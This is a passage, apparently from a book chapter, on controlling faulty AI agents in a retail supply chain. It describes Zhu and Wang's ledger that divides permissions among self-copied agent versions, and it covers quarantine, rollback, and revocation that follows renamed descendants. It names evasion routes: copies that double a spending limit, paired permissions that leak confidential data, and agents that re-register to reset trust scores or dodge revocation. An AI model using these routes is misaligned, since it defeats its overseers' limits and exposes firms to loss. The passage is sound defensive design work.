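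The carrier may reasonably readmit C sooner than the retailer does, because it loses more by doing without a healthy C and less by keeping a faulty one. But once B plans routes from C's forecasts again, those forecasts affect A through B's delivery times. The carrier should therefore tell the retailer when it readmits C, and the retailer can hold orders that depend on those times until C has passed the retailer's own trial.

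### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

The forecasting firm may send back something other than the old C, such as a new version or several copies. Zhu and Wang explain in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* how this can multiply permissions without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two new versions of itself. A reviewer finds both harmless, and each inherits the agent's permission, so together they can spend 200 units. If one version is also allowed to read confidential data and the other to send messages to outsiders, the pair can leak the data.

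Zhu and Wang's solution is to divide authority among the versions instead of copying it. A ledger outside the agents' control records each version's parent, its permissions and its spending, and maintains this limit:

amount already spent + amounts that active versions may still spend ≤ original grant.

If the agent has used 30 of its 100 units, its two successors can have at most 70 between them, such as 40 and 30. If the rules allow a permission only one holder, only one successor can inherit it. The ledger can also block particular combinations of permissions, such as reading confidential data and writing to outsiders.

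A replacement starts in quarantine, where it can run tests but has no permission to cause effects. Someone independent of the proposer has to approve it, and approvals from agents the proposer controls don't count. The ledger then disables the old version and activates the new one in a single transaction, so a crash halfway through can't leave both active.

Rolling back creates a new version too, even if its code is identical to an old one's. Suppose the successor with 40 units spends 10 and then fails, and the firm restores the original code. The restored version needs fresh approval and gets a new identity, with at most the remaining 30 units. If it got the original identity back, it might also get the original 100 units.

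*L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, has some similar rules. A copied agent gets permissions no wider than the original's, and retiring an agent also retires its descendants. But in Zhu and Wang's example, each of the two versions stays within the original's limit, so preventing the doubling requires somebody to track the total as well as limit each copy.

Zhu and Wang proved that their rules preserve the limit if every effect passes through the ledger's check and the records of descent are complete. They tested 32 decisions in two implementations, and all 64 results were correct. They also reproduced the decisions with two existing systems that modify or pass on their own code. But the prototype didn't verify signatures, and it relied on a fixed list of which parties were independent of one another.

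The retailer can't see how many copies of C the forecasting firm runs, but it can apply the same principle at its own gateways by setting one spending limit shared by all of the firm's agents. Ten copies of C could then commit the retailer to no more spending than one copy could.

### Returning under a new name

A bad system can also come back under a new identity. Its operator registers a new agent, F, with a new name and key, and F isn't on any of the retailer's lists of revoked agents. Blocking the fingerprint of C's software wouldn't help much, because changing a single character of the code changes the fingerprint.

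Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a system gains no authority by taking a new name. Revoking an ancestor also revokes its renamed descendants, even those that were offline at the time, and relabelling the old grant doesn't change this. A renamed system can regain authority only through a new grant from an independent source, so the weak point is whoever issues such grants. If the retailer's staff mistake F for an unrelated supplier's agent and give it a delegation, the ledger will correctly record F as having no connection to C.

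Trust scores can give an agent a reason to change its name. In AGENTCAP, for example, an isolated agent that registered again as a newcomer would regain its starting score at once, without having to earn it back. The remedy is to give newcomers no more trust than a revoked agent has at the start of its readmission. F would then begin with test questions, as C would. This slows down honest new suppliers, but the first step takes little effort if the retailer has the questions ready.

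The retailer should attach revocations to the company behind an agent as well as to the agent's key. Its contracts can require suppliers to disclose whether a new agent uses the model, memory or code of an agent that anyone has revoked. A supplier may lie or set up another company, so the retailer should keep the inputs that led C to forecast 4,000 cases and include them in every new agent's trial. If F makes the same forecast, the retailer should keep it out, because it has the same fault whether it is C under another name or an unrelated agent built on the same model.
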